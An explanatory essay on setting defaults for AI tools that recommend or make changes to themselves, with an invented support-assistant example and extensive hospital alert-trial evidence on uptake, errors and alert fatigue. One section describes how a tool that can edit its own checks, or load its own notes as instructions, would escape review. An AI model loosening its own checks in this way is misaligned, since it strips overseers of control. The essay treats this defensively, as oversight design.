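# Advise or act: setting defaults for AI tools that recommend changes to themselves

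## Listing what the tool may change and how much authority it has

Many AI tools now record how their work went and use the record to improve. A help-desk chatbot, coding assistant or research agent runs on written instructions, stored notes, settings and code, and its language model can draft new versions of most of these. A self-change is a change that such a tool proposes or makes to its own memory, prompts, settings, tools, code, model weights or checks. Whoever deploys the tool has to decide what happens after it proposes one. In an advisory-only design, the tool can only recommend the change, and a person has to make it. In an actuating design, the tool makes the change itself, sometimes after a test or after giving a person a chance to object.

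In an invented example, a software company uses an AI support assistant to answer customers' questions. The assistant's instructions, the text the model receives before every conversation, include a line promising annual subscribers a full refund within 30 days. The company cut the refund period to 14 days in the spring, but nobody updated the line. The assistant compares reopened tickets with the current policy page, traces a series of wrong answers to the line and drafts a replacement. Tools like this exist. *AskALCF* (2026) describes a support assistant for supercomputer users in which human reviewers must approve every change that reaches the live system.

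What happens to the draft depends on how much authority the company has given the tool. With the least authority, the tool adds the draft to a list of suggestions on an administration page. This is a passive alert, which a person may notice but which does not stop their work. The employee who owns the instructions may open the list that afternoon or never. An interruptive alert shows the draft in a box across the owner's screen, and the owner has to answer or dismiss it before going on. A stricter version, the required response, removes the dismiss button, so the owner must either accept the draft or reject it with a written reason. This takes more time and leaves a record, but the 30-day line still stays unchanged if the owner rejects the draft.

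With a veto window, the owner gets a notice that the 14-day line will take effect at noon tomorrow unless someone cancels it. If the owner is on holiday, the change goes through, whereas under any of the alerts it would not. Action after an automatic check needs no person. Software runs the edited instructions on a few hundred past questions, and the new line goes live if the refund answers improve and the others get no worse. On the top rung, the assistant rewrites the line without notice, and the owner finds out by reading the file or from a customer complaint. The order of the upper rungs is debatable, because a veto window that nobody watches gives less protection than a good automatic test. A company can also use both.

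You can quickly place a product on this ladder by asking what happens if nobody responds. By that test, passive and interruptive alerts belong together, since nothing changes in either case. *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support* (Blecker, Pandya and colleagues, 2019) describes one alert of each kind, both built to remind hospital clinicians to consider a drug for heart failure. One popped up when the clinician began an order, and the other was a link in a sidebar. Both led to the same dialogue box, where the clinician could order the drug, report a reason against it, or dismiss the message. Seven of the 12 clinicians did not quickly notice the sidebar link, so the format matters. Neither version ordered the drug by itself, so a trial comparing them can show how best to deliver advice, but not whether acting is better than advising.

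The hard stop, which sits beside the ladder, is a block that a person cannot pass alone. In the refund case, the system might block any update to the assistant while the 30-day line contradicts the policy page. Like an alert, the hard stop edits nothing, but it is still a form of action because an owner who disagrees cannot carry on. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) gives physical examples, which engineers call interlocks: a jet's reverse thrusters engage only once a gauge in the landing gear registers that the plane is on the ground, and a self-cleaning oven's door stays shut above 600°F. A sensor can read those simple conditions. It is usually harder to judge whether a line of instructions is wrong, so a hard stop built on that judgement will probably block some people who were right.

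People were grading machines' authority long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) turned that scale into a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They distinguished four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The support assistant gathers when it reads reopened tickets, analyses when it traces the errors to one line, and decides when it settles on the new wording. The advisory-only and actuating designs can be identical up to that point, but only the actuating design goes on to act by editing the file.

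That last function may deserve more care than the others. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports that, in a simulated control task with 30 people, participants benefited most when the machine carried out the actions, but only while everything worked. When the automation failed, people who had relied on it for that part recovered worse. The finding applies only loosely here, because the simulation required continuous control and self-changes are occasional. The likely parallel is an owner who has not opened the instruction file in a year and has to repair it in a hurry.

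Shneiderman objects to using a single scale because it suggests that more automation always means less human control, and he argues that good designs can offer plenty of both. He also recalls Sheridan's surprise at how seriously people had taken the published levels. The objection is fair for a product as a whole. For example, an assistant that edits its own instructions, records each edit and lets the owner undo it with one click leaves the owner with more control than an approval queue of 400 items would. But the ladder used here describes only who puts a particular change into effect, and a single scale is good enough for that.

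The people who deploy the tool also choose how much authority it has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer) and treats the level as a design decision separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent can still be required to ask before each step. By the same reasoning, one tool can have different levels of autonomy for different tasks. For example, the support assistant may answer customers without supervision but need a person's approval to change a line of its own instructions.

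### What a tool can change about itself

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a language model plus a harness, the code around the model that builds its prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of its state. The distinction is useful because people can read most of the harness but not the model. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists memory, skills, tools, architecture and model parameters as things an agent's updates can change. Someone setting a default also has to consider ordinary settings and the tool's own checks and permissions.

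| What changes | In the support assistant | How visible | How reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and memory | A stored remark that refund questions often go wrong | Anyone can read the entry; its influence on later answers is hard to see | Deleting it is easy; finding everything that grew out of it is not |
| Prompts and instructions | The 30-day line | High: old and new text fit side by side | High for the text, less so for its effects |
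| Settings | Which model answers, or how sure it must be before it replies | High for the value, low for the consequences | High if the tool logs the old value |
| Tools, skills and code | The routine that issues refunds | High for people who read code | High with version control, except for what the code has already done |
| Model weights | Further training on past tickets | Very low: the change shows only in behaviour | Only by going back to a saved copy of the model |
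| Checks and permissions | The test that an edit must pass, or the right to issue refunds | High for the rule, low for what a looser rule lets in | Restoring the rule does not undo what passed in the meantime |

The bottom row differs from the others because it affects all of them. A tool that can loosen its own test has in effect given itself more authority in every other row, because "action after an automatic check" provides little protection once the tool can rewrite the check. Builders of self-changing agents often prevent the agents from changing such checks. The system in *Hyperagents* (2026) can edit its own prompts, tools, memory and control flow but not the evaluator that scores it, and the robot controller in *ETA* (2026) may propose updates but cannot rewrite its safety rules.

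The same words can belong in several rows, depending on where the tool stores them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares the places where an agent keeps information according to their persistence, observability, authority, scope and reversibility. Its example is a sentence saying that a certain user prefers the fastest option even at a higher price. On a web page, the sentence is an unverified claim. In long-term memory it becomes a preference, and in a workflow rule or a template for tool calls it can lead the agent to spend money. The paper concludes that permission to store something should not count as permission to act on it. For the support assistant, this means that free note-taking is harmless only while the notes don't act as instructions. If the harness loads them into every conversation, the assistant can in effect rewrite its instructions,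 even if the owner guards the instruction file.

Changes are also harder to reverse than they look. Rollback means returning the tool to its state before a change, and Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested a partial rollback. Tallam edited an agent's description of itself to make it brisk and decisive, let it build up memories under that description, then restored the original text but kept the memories. A second model rated the agent's decisiveness at 2.0 before the edit, 7.0 with the edit and the memories, and 5.4 after Tallam restored the text, so about two-thirds of the shift remained (3.4 of 5.0 points).

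That evidence is thin, since it comes from five tasks and one family of models. Tallam's follow-up with models from two companies did not include a run that restored the prompt and also cleared the memory, so it cannot separate the effect of lingering memory from the ordinary variation in answers when any surrounding text changes. Still, the advice to save the memory together with the prompt and restore both is easy to follow. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) states that even a complete rollback restores the configuration but cannot reverse what the agent has already done in the outside world. If the assistant had put in a wrong refund period by itself, restoring the old line would not undo the emails already sent with that error.

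### Uptake, errors and accountability

Three outcomes can be used to compare designs. One is uptake, the share of recommendations that lead to the recommended action. This is stricter than counting clicks, because a change that the owner accepts but leaves in an unpublished draft doesn't count. Uptake works well for comparing one alert with another but poorly for comparing an alert with a tool that acts, because a tool that makes every change it proposes scores 100% whether the changes are good or bad.

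Errors therefore need their own count, and there are two kinds. A harmful change can get through, or a good change can be lost or delayed. The catch rate is the share of harmful changes that a reviewer or an automatic check stops, and the false-block rate is the share of good changes that they stop. Both rates have to be considered together. If a tool proposes 100 changes, 10 of them harmful, a reviewer with a catch rate of 80% and a false-block rate of 20% stops 8 harmful changes and 18 good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a harmful change would do, and on whether the 18 good changes are delayed or lost.

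Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, measured how often agents accepted harmful updates and missed improvements when revising their own written skills while trading in a partly simulated market. They compared an open rule for accepting updates with a guarded one that rejected updates showing too little improvement or a regression, then tested every candidate on tasks that hadn't been used in the decision. The guarded rule cut harmful accepted updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. Under either rule, the agents' own validation agreed with the later test only a little over half the time, and Lin and colleagues attributed the added stability mainly to accepting fewer updates. A check that works this way may be enough for changes that are hard to undo, but the fall in harmful updates doesn't show that it can tell good updates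 from bad ones.

Accountability concerns who answers for a change or for failing to make one. This depends on the tool's rung on the ladder, which is easy to overlook. If the 30-day line stays in place because the owner ignored a passive alert, the owner has to explain why they did nothing. If a bad edit takes effect because a one-day veto window passed during the owner's holiday, the person who chose that window has at least as much to explain.

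Much of the evidence on uptake and errors comes from hospitals, where record software has for years recommended tests and drugs to clinicians. Hospitals have run many randomized trials of these alerts, and the software logs each alert and what the clinician did next. Nothing comparable exists for self-changing AI tools. Hospital staff are also like the owner of the support assistant in that they are busy with something else when the advice arrives.

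The analogy between clinical alerts and a tool's proposals to change itself is weak in other ways. A clinical alert usually concerns one patient, whom the clinician can examine, and a mistaken order affects that patient, while the refund line affects every customer who asks. The heart-failure reminder that Blecker and colleagues tested recommended a drug with known benefits and listed the usual reasons against it, whereas a tool's proposal to edit itself may rest on a few dozen tickets and a test run. *AskALCF* warns that small prompt changes can produce apparent gains that disappear when the test is repeated. The software behind a clinical alert does not alter itself when a clinician accepts the advice, but an accepted self-change can affect what the tool proposes next. Hospital trials are therefore a fair guide to whether people notice advice and act on it, but a much poorer guide to whether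 they should have accepted it.

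## Deciding how a recommendation reaches people

The support assistant's refund draft can wait in a list or pop up over the owner's screen. Several research teams have tested this choice in hospitals and clinics by giving clinicians the same advice in randomly chosen forms.

One of the widest differences appeared at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. For *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) studied neurology clinics that did not require every patient to be screened for suicide risk. As each patient checked in, a statistical model estimated the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. In the 596 of 7,732 visits where the estimate reached the 2% threshold, the record system picked one of two displays at random. In 289 visits, a window opened over the chart. In the other 307, the words "elevated suicide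 risk score" appeared in the patient summary panel, and the same window opened only if the clinician moved the cursor over them. From the window, the clinician could choose to assess the patient's risk in person.

Clinicians chose to do so in 121 of the interruptive visits (42%) and 12 of the passive ones (4%). Two of the researchers then checked the notes from every visit for a written assessment and found one in 63 of the interruptive visits (22%) and 11 of the passive ones (4%).

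### Clicks and completed actions

In almost half of the interruptive visits where the clinician clicked to screen (58 of 121), the notes contained no record of an assessment. After the passive display, that happened in only one visit of 12. The likely reason is that a clinician who goes looking for a warning has already half decided to act, whereas a clinician with a window in the way has to press something. In some of the 58 visits, the clinician may have asked the patient and written nothing down, so the true gap could be smaller. Still, the choice of measure matters a great deal here. The interruptive display did about eleven times as well as the passive one by clicks, and about six times as well by documented assessments. (Walsh and colleagues write of an 18-fold difference, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference between rates when one of them is as high as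 42%.)

The passive display may even have done harm. A year earlier, with no alert, clinicians in the same clinics had documented an assessment in 64 of 832 comparable visits, or 8%. This comparison wasn't randomized, so other changes between the two years may explain the difference. But the system randomized each visit separately, so the same clinician could get the window for some patients and only the panel for others. Clinicians may have come to read the absence of a window as a sign that all was well. That would be automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of checking. Similarly, an owner who gets pop-ups for some of the assistant's proposals could stop opening the list that holds the rest.

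People can also give false answers when software forces them to respond. In *General practitioner and nurse practitioner attitudes towards electronic reminders in primary care*, a qualitative study, participants worried that colleagues often recorded incorrect information when the software made them enter something, or changed how they worked to avoid setting off the reminder. More cautious or less experienced clinicians did value such reminders. An owner who has to type a reason for rejecting every draft may soon type "not needed" without reading the draft.

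The people who run an alert may not notice any of this, because they often measure something else. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports that hospital administrators called an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to safety events. The clinicians who received the alerts wanted them to change care and improve patients' health.

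A completed action can still fall short of its intended result. *Electronic Health Record Alerts to Improve Lipid Lowering* (2026) followed heart-attack patients while their health system replaced a passive cholesterol alert with an active one. Clinicians prescribed considerably more of the stronger cholesterol drugs after the switch, but the share of patients who reached their cholesterol targets improved by similar amounts under both alerts. The study compared results over time and was not randomized, so other changes in care may have affected them.

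When a tool recommends a change to itself, its design partly determines whether a click leads directly to action. A button under the refund draft can publish the new line, whereas a suicide assessment takes a conversation. If the button only opens a ticket for another team, the company should expect a gap between click and action like the one at Vanderbilt. The company can measure that gap by comparing the live instructions with the accepted draft a week later, then checking whether customers now hear the right refund period.

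### Recommendations that nobody saw

Many recommendations fail before anyone can click on them. In *A Randomized Trial of the Effectiveness of On-demand versus Computer-triggered Drug Decision*, Tamblyn, Huang and colleagues (2008) followed 28 family doctors in Montreal and 3,449 of their patients for six months. The doctors wrote prescriptions on a handheld device, and software checked them for excessive doses, allergies, drug interactions and similar problems. For half the doctors, the software displayed problems automatically when they opened a chart or sent a prescription. The other half had to request a drug review from a menu. All the doctors could choose how severe a problem had to be for the software to show it.

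The on-demand version is appealing because doctors already seek advice this way, asking a specialist or looking something up when they are in doubt. But it only works if they recognize when they need advice. Tamblyn and colleagues cite earlier research in which even physicians who were confident of spotting relevant drug problems identified only 51% of them.

| | On demand | Triggered |
|---|---|---|
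| Problems the software identified | 4,445 | 6,505 |
| Hidden by the doctor's severity setting | 2,524 | 4,402 |
| Unseen because the doctor was not using the system | 1,320 | 1,435 |
| Seen by the doctor | 41 (0.9%) | 668 (10.3%) |
| Prescription revised | 31 | 81 |
| Revised, as a share of problems seen | 75.6% | 12.1% |
| Revised, as a share of all problems | 0.7% | 1.2% |

Triggering the alerts increased the share of problems that doctors saw elevenfold but less than doubled the share they fixed. Out of every 1,000 problems, doctors with triggered alerts saw about 94 more than the others and fixed five or six more, which is roughly one extra correction for every 17 extra alerts.

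The 75.6%, like any figure of its kind, deserves suspicion. The on-demand doctors almost never asked for advice, but someone who saw only that number would conclude that on-demand advice works very well. By subtraction, there were about 600 problems they could have seen if they had requested a review while already using the system, and they looked at 41. A vendor reports the same kind of figure when it advertises how often owners accept the suggestions they open.

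The severity setting hid more problems than anything else. By default it left out the mildest category, which had held over half of the problems before the trial. Five of the 14 doctors with triggered alerts restricted them to the most serious level. The case for that restriction is weakened by the doctors' disagreement with some of the ratings. They changed the ratings of 12.3% of the most severe problems they saw and 12.6% of those one level down. For about three-quarters of the alerts they ignored, doctors said that they already knew of the interaction, that the benefit outweighed the risk, or that the problem was clinically unimportant. For another 17%, they said the drug or disease information was wrong.

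By the end of the trial, patients in the two groups were about equally likely to have at least one prescribing problem (adjusted odds ratio 1.03), but the odds of duplicate treatments were 45% lower among patients whose doctors received triggered alerts. The sample of 28 doctors was small, and the on-demand group had used the system much less even before the trial, writing 16 electronic prescriptions per 100 visits against 29 in the other group. Part of the difference in the alerts the two groups saw therefore probably reflects existing differences between the doctors.

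Reminders about laboratory tests failed to increase testing in two studies, for different reasons. *Impact of non-interruptive medication laboratory monitoring alerts in ambulatory care* (Lo, Matheny and Seger, 2009) tested reminders that did not require a response, and found that they did not get clinicians to order more of the recommended tests. An earlier trial, *A randomized trial of electronic clinical reminders to improve medication laboratory monitoring* (Matheny, Sequist and colleagues, 2008), also found no effect, but clinicians there were already ordering the appropriate tests at high rates, so even a prominent reminder could add little. Before blaming the format, a company should therefore check how many of the assistant's good proposals the owner was already adopting without being prompted.

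### Prominence and timing

In *Making electronic prescribing alerts more effective*, Scott, Shah and colleagues (2011) used a simulation to test how much an alert's prominence alone affects prescribing errors. Each of 24 junior doctors completed 30 prescribing tasks on a prototype system. For each task, the system randomly showed a modal (interruptive) alert, a non-modal (passive) alert, or no alert. Compared with no alert, the odds of a prescribing error were 3.2 times lower with the non-modal alert and 11.6 times lower with the modal one.

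The passive alert therefore helped a good deal, which is surprising given the Vanderbilt result. The difference may be due to the setting, since doctors in a simulation have no patient in front of them and have not spent the previous year dismissing irrelevant alerts from the same system. The experiment is better evidence of how much alerts can help when people are paying attention than of how much they will help in a busy clinic.

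*Building Electronic Tools To Enhance and Reinforce CArdiovascular REcommendations for Heart Failure* (Mukhopadhyay, 2025) describes a trial, BETTER CARE-HF, that tested two ways of prompting cardiologists to prescribe mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists in ordinary practice. These drugs prolong life in many patients with heart failure, but about two-thirds of eligible patients do not receive them. The trial divided 180 cardiologists in the New York area into three equal groups, according to MDedge's *EHR alerts boosted MRA prescribing to patients with HFrEF*. One group got an alert about the individual patient during the visit. Another got a monthly message listing all their untreated patients who were suitable for the drug. The third got neither, but the software ran the alert silently to record which patients qualified and when, according to *Digital and algorithmic strategies for guideline-directed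 medical therapy initiation and up-titration* (2026).

Cardiologists newly prescribed the drug to 29.6% of 755 patients in the alert group, 15.6% of 812 in the message group and 11.7% of 644 in the comparison group. The raw prescribing rate was almost twice as high with the alert as with the message, but adjusting for differences between individual cardiologists reduced the ratio to 1.52 (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 2.21). The alert was probably better, but the size of its advantage is quite uncertain.

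It also can't show that interruption made the difference, because the alert and the message differed in several ways. The alert appeared at the top of the chart while the patient was there, with the relevant results in one place and the order already filled in. The message came between visits and could cover dozens of people. One cardiologist who tried an early version said "I basically just ignored them because there were so many patients". Another wanted to know when each patient was next due, and would not look it up. MDedge also reports that the designers had deliberately made the alert less intrusive. The comparison is therefore better evidence for good timing and prepared orders than for blocking the screen.

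The most surprising result was that the alert increased prescribing more among the busiest cardiologists than among the rest. Among the third with the most visits, the prescribing rate was 31.2% with the alert, 10.3% with the message and 5.5% with neither. Among the rest, the rates were 28.2%, 19.6% and 14.8%. Mukhopadhyay suggests that tools that save time and mental effort may be more useful in busy practices. This subgroup finding needs to be replicated, but it is encouraging for anyone whose reviewers are short of time, as the support assistant's owner probably is.

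Timing also seems to matter to people who work with AI tools. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), from the software company JetBrains, observed 15 professional developers for five days while a coding assistant offered unrequested suggestions about code quality. Across 229 interventions, the developers accepted suggestions more readily just after a commit, when they had saved a finished piece of work, than in the middle of a task. The study is small, and the suggestions concerned the developers' code, not the assistant's own instructions. Still, the approach is easy to copy. The refund draft could appear just after the owner saves another edit to the instructions, when the file is open and the previous task is finished.

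### A required response that made no difference

If an interruption draws more attention than a passive notice, requiring a written reason should draw even more. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested this with 1,963 hospital clinicians in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*. The alert warned against ordering the blood thinner warfarin with a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (a painkiller such as ibuprofen), because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. One group got the hospital software's standard passive alert, and the other got an alert they had to respond to before continuing. According to the trial's registry entry, MedPath's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*, the researchers predicted that clinicians would be significantly less likely to prescribe the pair if they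 had to pause and enter a specific reason for overriding the alert.

Clinicians in the trial by Strom and colleagues did not follow the alert more often when it required a response. They refrained from reordering the drug, as advised, after 114 of 464 alerts that required a response (25%) and 154 of 560 passive ones (28%). The adjusted odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the required response, with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 2.16. The trial found no sign of the expected advantage, but it did not show that the two alerts are equally good, because that range includes both a worthwhile benefit and a substantial harm. It also can't show whether either alert was better than none, because every clinician got one or the other.

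A required reason may be too easy to supply. A doctor can say that a patient needs both drugs and carry on, whether or not they have thought about it. When Strom's team tried a nearly hard stop against another drug combination, clinicians complied after 57.2% of alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But Penn Medicine reports that the hospital's review board ended that trial early because four patients had their treatment delayed.

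Results were also disappointing for statins, the common cholesterol drugs. Adusumalli and colleagues gave some cardiologists a passive prompt that they had to open themselves and gave others a prompt that they had to answer before continuing. According to Physician's Weekly, neither prompt significantly changed prescribing overall, although the forced choice slightly increased optimal dosing in a subgroup. In a later trial by Adusumalli and colleagues with 158 primary care clinicians, summarised in *Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease* (2025), a forced choice raised the share of patients who started a statin by 5.5 percentage points. But those clinicians also received a monthly comparison with their peers, which may account for some or most of the increase.

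A tool that works in a pilot can also fail in a larger trial. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* (2026) reviews passive prompts meant to reduce overtreatment of older people with diabetes. The designers had interviewed clinicians and refined the prompts with them. Adherence to the guideline rose by about 5.1 percentage points in two pilot clinics, but the full randomized trial found no effect. Clinics that help design a tool are probably more willing to use it than clinics that only receive it. Similarly, the team that builds a self-changing assistant may be more willing to use it than the teams that later have to review its proposals.

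### What separates large effects from small ones

Mukhopadhyay cites a meta-analysis in which tools of this kind improved prescribing by an average of only 4.4 percentage points, compared with an 18-point difference between the alert group and usual care in BETTER CARE-HF. The American College of Cardiology's *PROMPT-HF Trial* (2022) describes another heart-failure trial, in which the difference was 7 points. With alerts, 25.7% of patients had a further class of recommended drug added within 30 days, against 18.7% without them.

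*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of alerts that appear at the moment of prescribing, and 58 of the studies reported a benefit. The randomized trials, which were more rigorous, found a benefit less often (8 of 13) than the other studies did (50 of 56). Most studies did not meet the reviewers' quality criteria, and studies that found a benefit may have been more likely to be published.

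None of the 13 randomized trials used passive alerts. The four studies of passive alerts all reported improvement, but they compared prescribing before and after the alert was introduced, so other changes could explain the improvement. Bell and colleagues conclude that interruptive alerts are likely to be more effective, but that the most important factor is probably how the alert is designed and fits into people's work. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (2026) is the plan for a trial in 181 primary care practices that will allow a cleaner comparison. Clinicians will see either nothing, a passive flag on patients at elevated risk of overdose, or the same flag with prompts that require a choice or a justification. The trial has no results yet.

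Relevance explains some of the variation. BETTER CARE-HF excluded patients with low blood pressure, high potassium, poor kidney function or a known intolerance before any alert appeared, which removed most of the usual reasons for saying no. The Montreal software treated a drug that a patient had taken for 20 years the same as a new one. Bell and colleagues' breakdown by type of alert is consistent with this. Where they could isolate the effect, warnings about doses outside the normal range helped in 6 of 7 studies, but warnings about interactions between drugs helped in only 5 of 10. A dose warning usually points to a specific correction, but doctors have often already considered the problem in an interaction warning and have to find an alternative themselves.

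People also act more readily when they are shown the next step. In a trial with 402 primary care physicians, reported by RheumNow, 62% chose an alternative treatment when the record system offered two or more suitable ones, compared with 44% when it offered one. A draft of the new refund line, with a publish button and a second, more cautious wording, should therefore lead to action more often than a note that the current line seems out of date.

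The effect of the number of competing alerts is harder to assess, because none of these trials varied it directly. The indirect evidence favours sending fewer. The Vanderbilt model singled out 8% of visits, and BETTER CARE-HF concerned one class of drug, while the Montreal software found more than three problems per patient. If the assistant drafts forty changes a week, it would be reasonable to interrupt the owner for the one that misstates company policy and put the changes of tone in a list.

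A well-timed window with a large publish button will speed up the approval of bad changes as well as good ones, which is a drawback when nobody yet knows whether a recommendation is right. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026) reports that the share of sinus-infection patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30% after a hospital system began showing clinicians an alert that had been running silently. Clinicians took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge it. That may be enough time to choose a standard antibiotic that experts have already agreed on, but it is very little time for an owner to work out whether a new line in the assistant's instructions will mislead customers.

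## Counting what interruption and blocking cost

An alert that takes seven seconds to dismiss seems to cost almost nothing. The time adds up, though, because people usually see many alerts for each decision that changes. To put a price on an alert, divide the average number of alerts per case by the improvement they bring:

*alerts per extra success = alerts per case ÷ (success rate with the alert − success rate without it)*

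Blecker and colleagues tested the heart-failure reminder in 958 hospital stays by patients with heart failure. Patients with even record numbers got the pop-up version and those with odd numbers got the passive one. With the passive version, 74.2% of patients went home on an ACE inhibitor or a closely related drug, compared with 79.6% with the pop-up. It therefore took about 19 stays with pop-ups to get one more patient treated. The median stay set off 14 alerts, so each extra patient treated took very roughly 260 alerts.

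Using the median makes that estimate too low, because some stays set off far more alerts than others. AHRQ's *Health Information Technology in Heart Failure Care*, a page from the US agency that funded the work, gives a mean of over 25 alerts per stay, which would raise the estimate to about 460. AHRQ's own figure is 358, probably because it counts prescriptions written in hospital instead of those at discharge. The researchers considered even 358 too many. The statistical uncertainty is larger than any of these differences. The p-value was 0.05, and if the two groups were about the same size, the true improvement could plausibly be between almost zero and 11 percentage points.

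Clinicians responded to only 1.7% of the pop-ups, but they gave some response in 40.6% of the stays with pop-ups, against 13.1% of the others. The rate per stay is much higher because the pop-up kept coming back. If each alert has a 1.7% chance of a response, 25 alerts produce about 0.4 responses per stay. Many of the responses were not prescriptions. In 33.1% of the stays with pop-ups, a clinician recorded a reason why the patient should not have the drug. A count of prescriptions leaves out these reasons, which are useful to the next clinician.

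Figures like these are easy to misread. In PROMPT-HF, the outpatient heart-failure trial, the 7-point difference works out at one extra medication for every 14 patients. The cardiology magazine DAIC reports it as one for every 14 alerts, which would be almost 20 times better than one for every 260, but that almost certainly ignores repeated alerts about the same person. The comparable number for Blecker's pop-up is 19 patients, which is not very different. By the same measure, the suicide-screening window at Vanderbilt led to one extra documented assessment for every five or six visits. However, MDedge reports that a similar heart-failure alert for 920 hospital inpatients made no detectable difference, even though it came with a set of orders that were easy to place.

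### Alert fatigue and the override rate

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts, including important ones, because there are so many. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. One is overload, in which people get too many alerts at once to sort the useful ones from the rest. The other is desensitization, in which people gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. The researchers used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who typically received over 4,000 care reminders and about 1,000 drug warnings a year.

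The results mostly supported overload as the explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference, and acceptance of six newly launched reminders did not decline over time.

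If each additional reminder lowers acceptance by 30%, adding one can reduce the total number accepted. A clinician who accepts 20% of reminders when there are three per visit accepts 0.60 per visit. With a fourth, acceptance would drop to 14%, or 0.56 per visit. The clinicians in the study received a median of 3.2 reminders per visit, so many of them may already have been past the point where another reminder reduces the total. This is only a rough guide, because Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians, and those who got more reminders may have differed in other ways.

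Passive alerts can also lose their effect. In *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020) studied a hospital in Seoul where drug warnings appeared as text beneath the prescription and never interrupted the doctor's work. Over 18 months, 993 doctors received 2.7 million warnings and overrode 61.9% of them. The override rate began to climb after about a year, and it rose more among doctors who received more warnings. That looks more like desensitization than Ancker's results do, although a single hospital's trend could have other causes. Asking people whether they are tired of alerts may not reveal desensitization. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some participants said that useless alerts caused them less fatigue because they had stopped relying on the alerts.

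A high override rate doesn't prove fatigue, because people also override alerts that are wrong. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts. Average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%, and reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The appropriate share was at least 63% for allergy alerts, but ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. The second range is so wide that the studies probably used different standards for what counted as appropriate, as well as studying different doctors. All five studies that looked for harm from inappropriate overrides found more adverse drug effects.

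The Seoul hospital's override rate is not very informative by itself. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) had a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse review the records behind 382 alerts in the emergency department and judge both the alert and the doctor's response.

| | Alert relevant to the patient | Alert not relevant |
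|---|---|---|
| Doctor overrode it | 15 | 340 |
| Doctor followed it | 13 | 8 |
| Reviewers could not judge the response | 0 | 6 |

The doctors were nearly always right to override, because only 28 of the alerts (7.3%) were relevant. But they also overrode more than half of those 28, which is the real harm of alert fatigue. Of the 21 alerts they clearly followed, 8 were bad advice, so a designer who counted every accepted alert as a success would have been wrong about more than a third of them. These numbers make the system look worse than it was, because the researchers chose types of alert that doctors often overrode. The reviewers also agreed with one another only moderately about the alerts, and less about the doctors' responses.

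The computer logs were misleading too. They recorded 182 of the 382 alerts as heeded, but the reviewers found that doctors had in effect overridden at least 155 of those. Doctors often deleted the prescription when the warning appeared, then prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours. The owner of the support assistant could likewise accept the new refund line to clear the screen and change it back the next day.

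Most proposed remedies for alert fatigue are to send fewer alerts or rank them by severity. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* also describes software that learns which alerts a particular prescriber ignores and suppresses them. The evidence for these ideas comes from single-site studies. Suppressing ignored alerts seems risky for a self-changing tool, because an owner who ignores everything would teach the assistant to stop reporting anything. Cutting repeats is safer, and more than a quarter of the reminders in Ancker's study were repeats for the same clinician and patient within a year. The assistant could wait for new evidence before again proposing a draft the owner has rejected.

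### Four delayed treatments

A hard stop avoids the problem of ignored alerts. In the Strom team's trial of a near hard stop, the software refused any order that would put a patient on both warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that increases the risk of bleeding when taken with warfarin. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, clinicians could get past the block by stating that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia or by phoning the pharmacist. In the control group, a pharmacist followed the hospitals' usual practice of phoning the clinician to warn about the combination.

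Of 194 blocks, 111 (57.2%) got the desired response. At the control group's rate of 13.5%, 26 would have, so the block produced about 85 extra desired responses. There were four delays, two of the antibiotic and two of warfarin, or about one for every 21 extra desired responses. Because this rate is based on only four delays, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from one in 8 to one in 80.

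The desired response was also a weak measure of success. It meant that the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, whether or not the patient needed it. Giving up on an essential prescription therefore counted as a success, and some or all of the four delayed patients may be among the 111.

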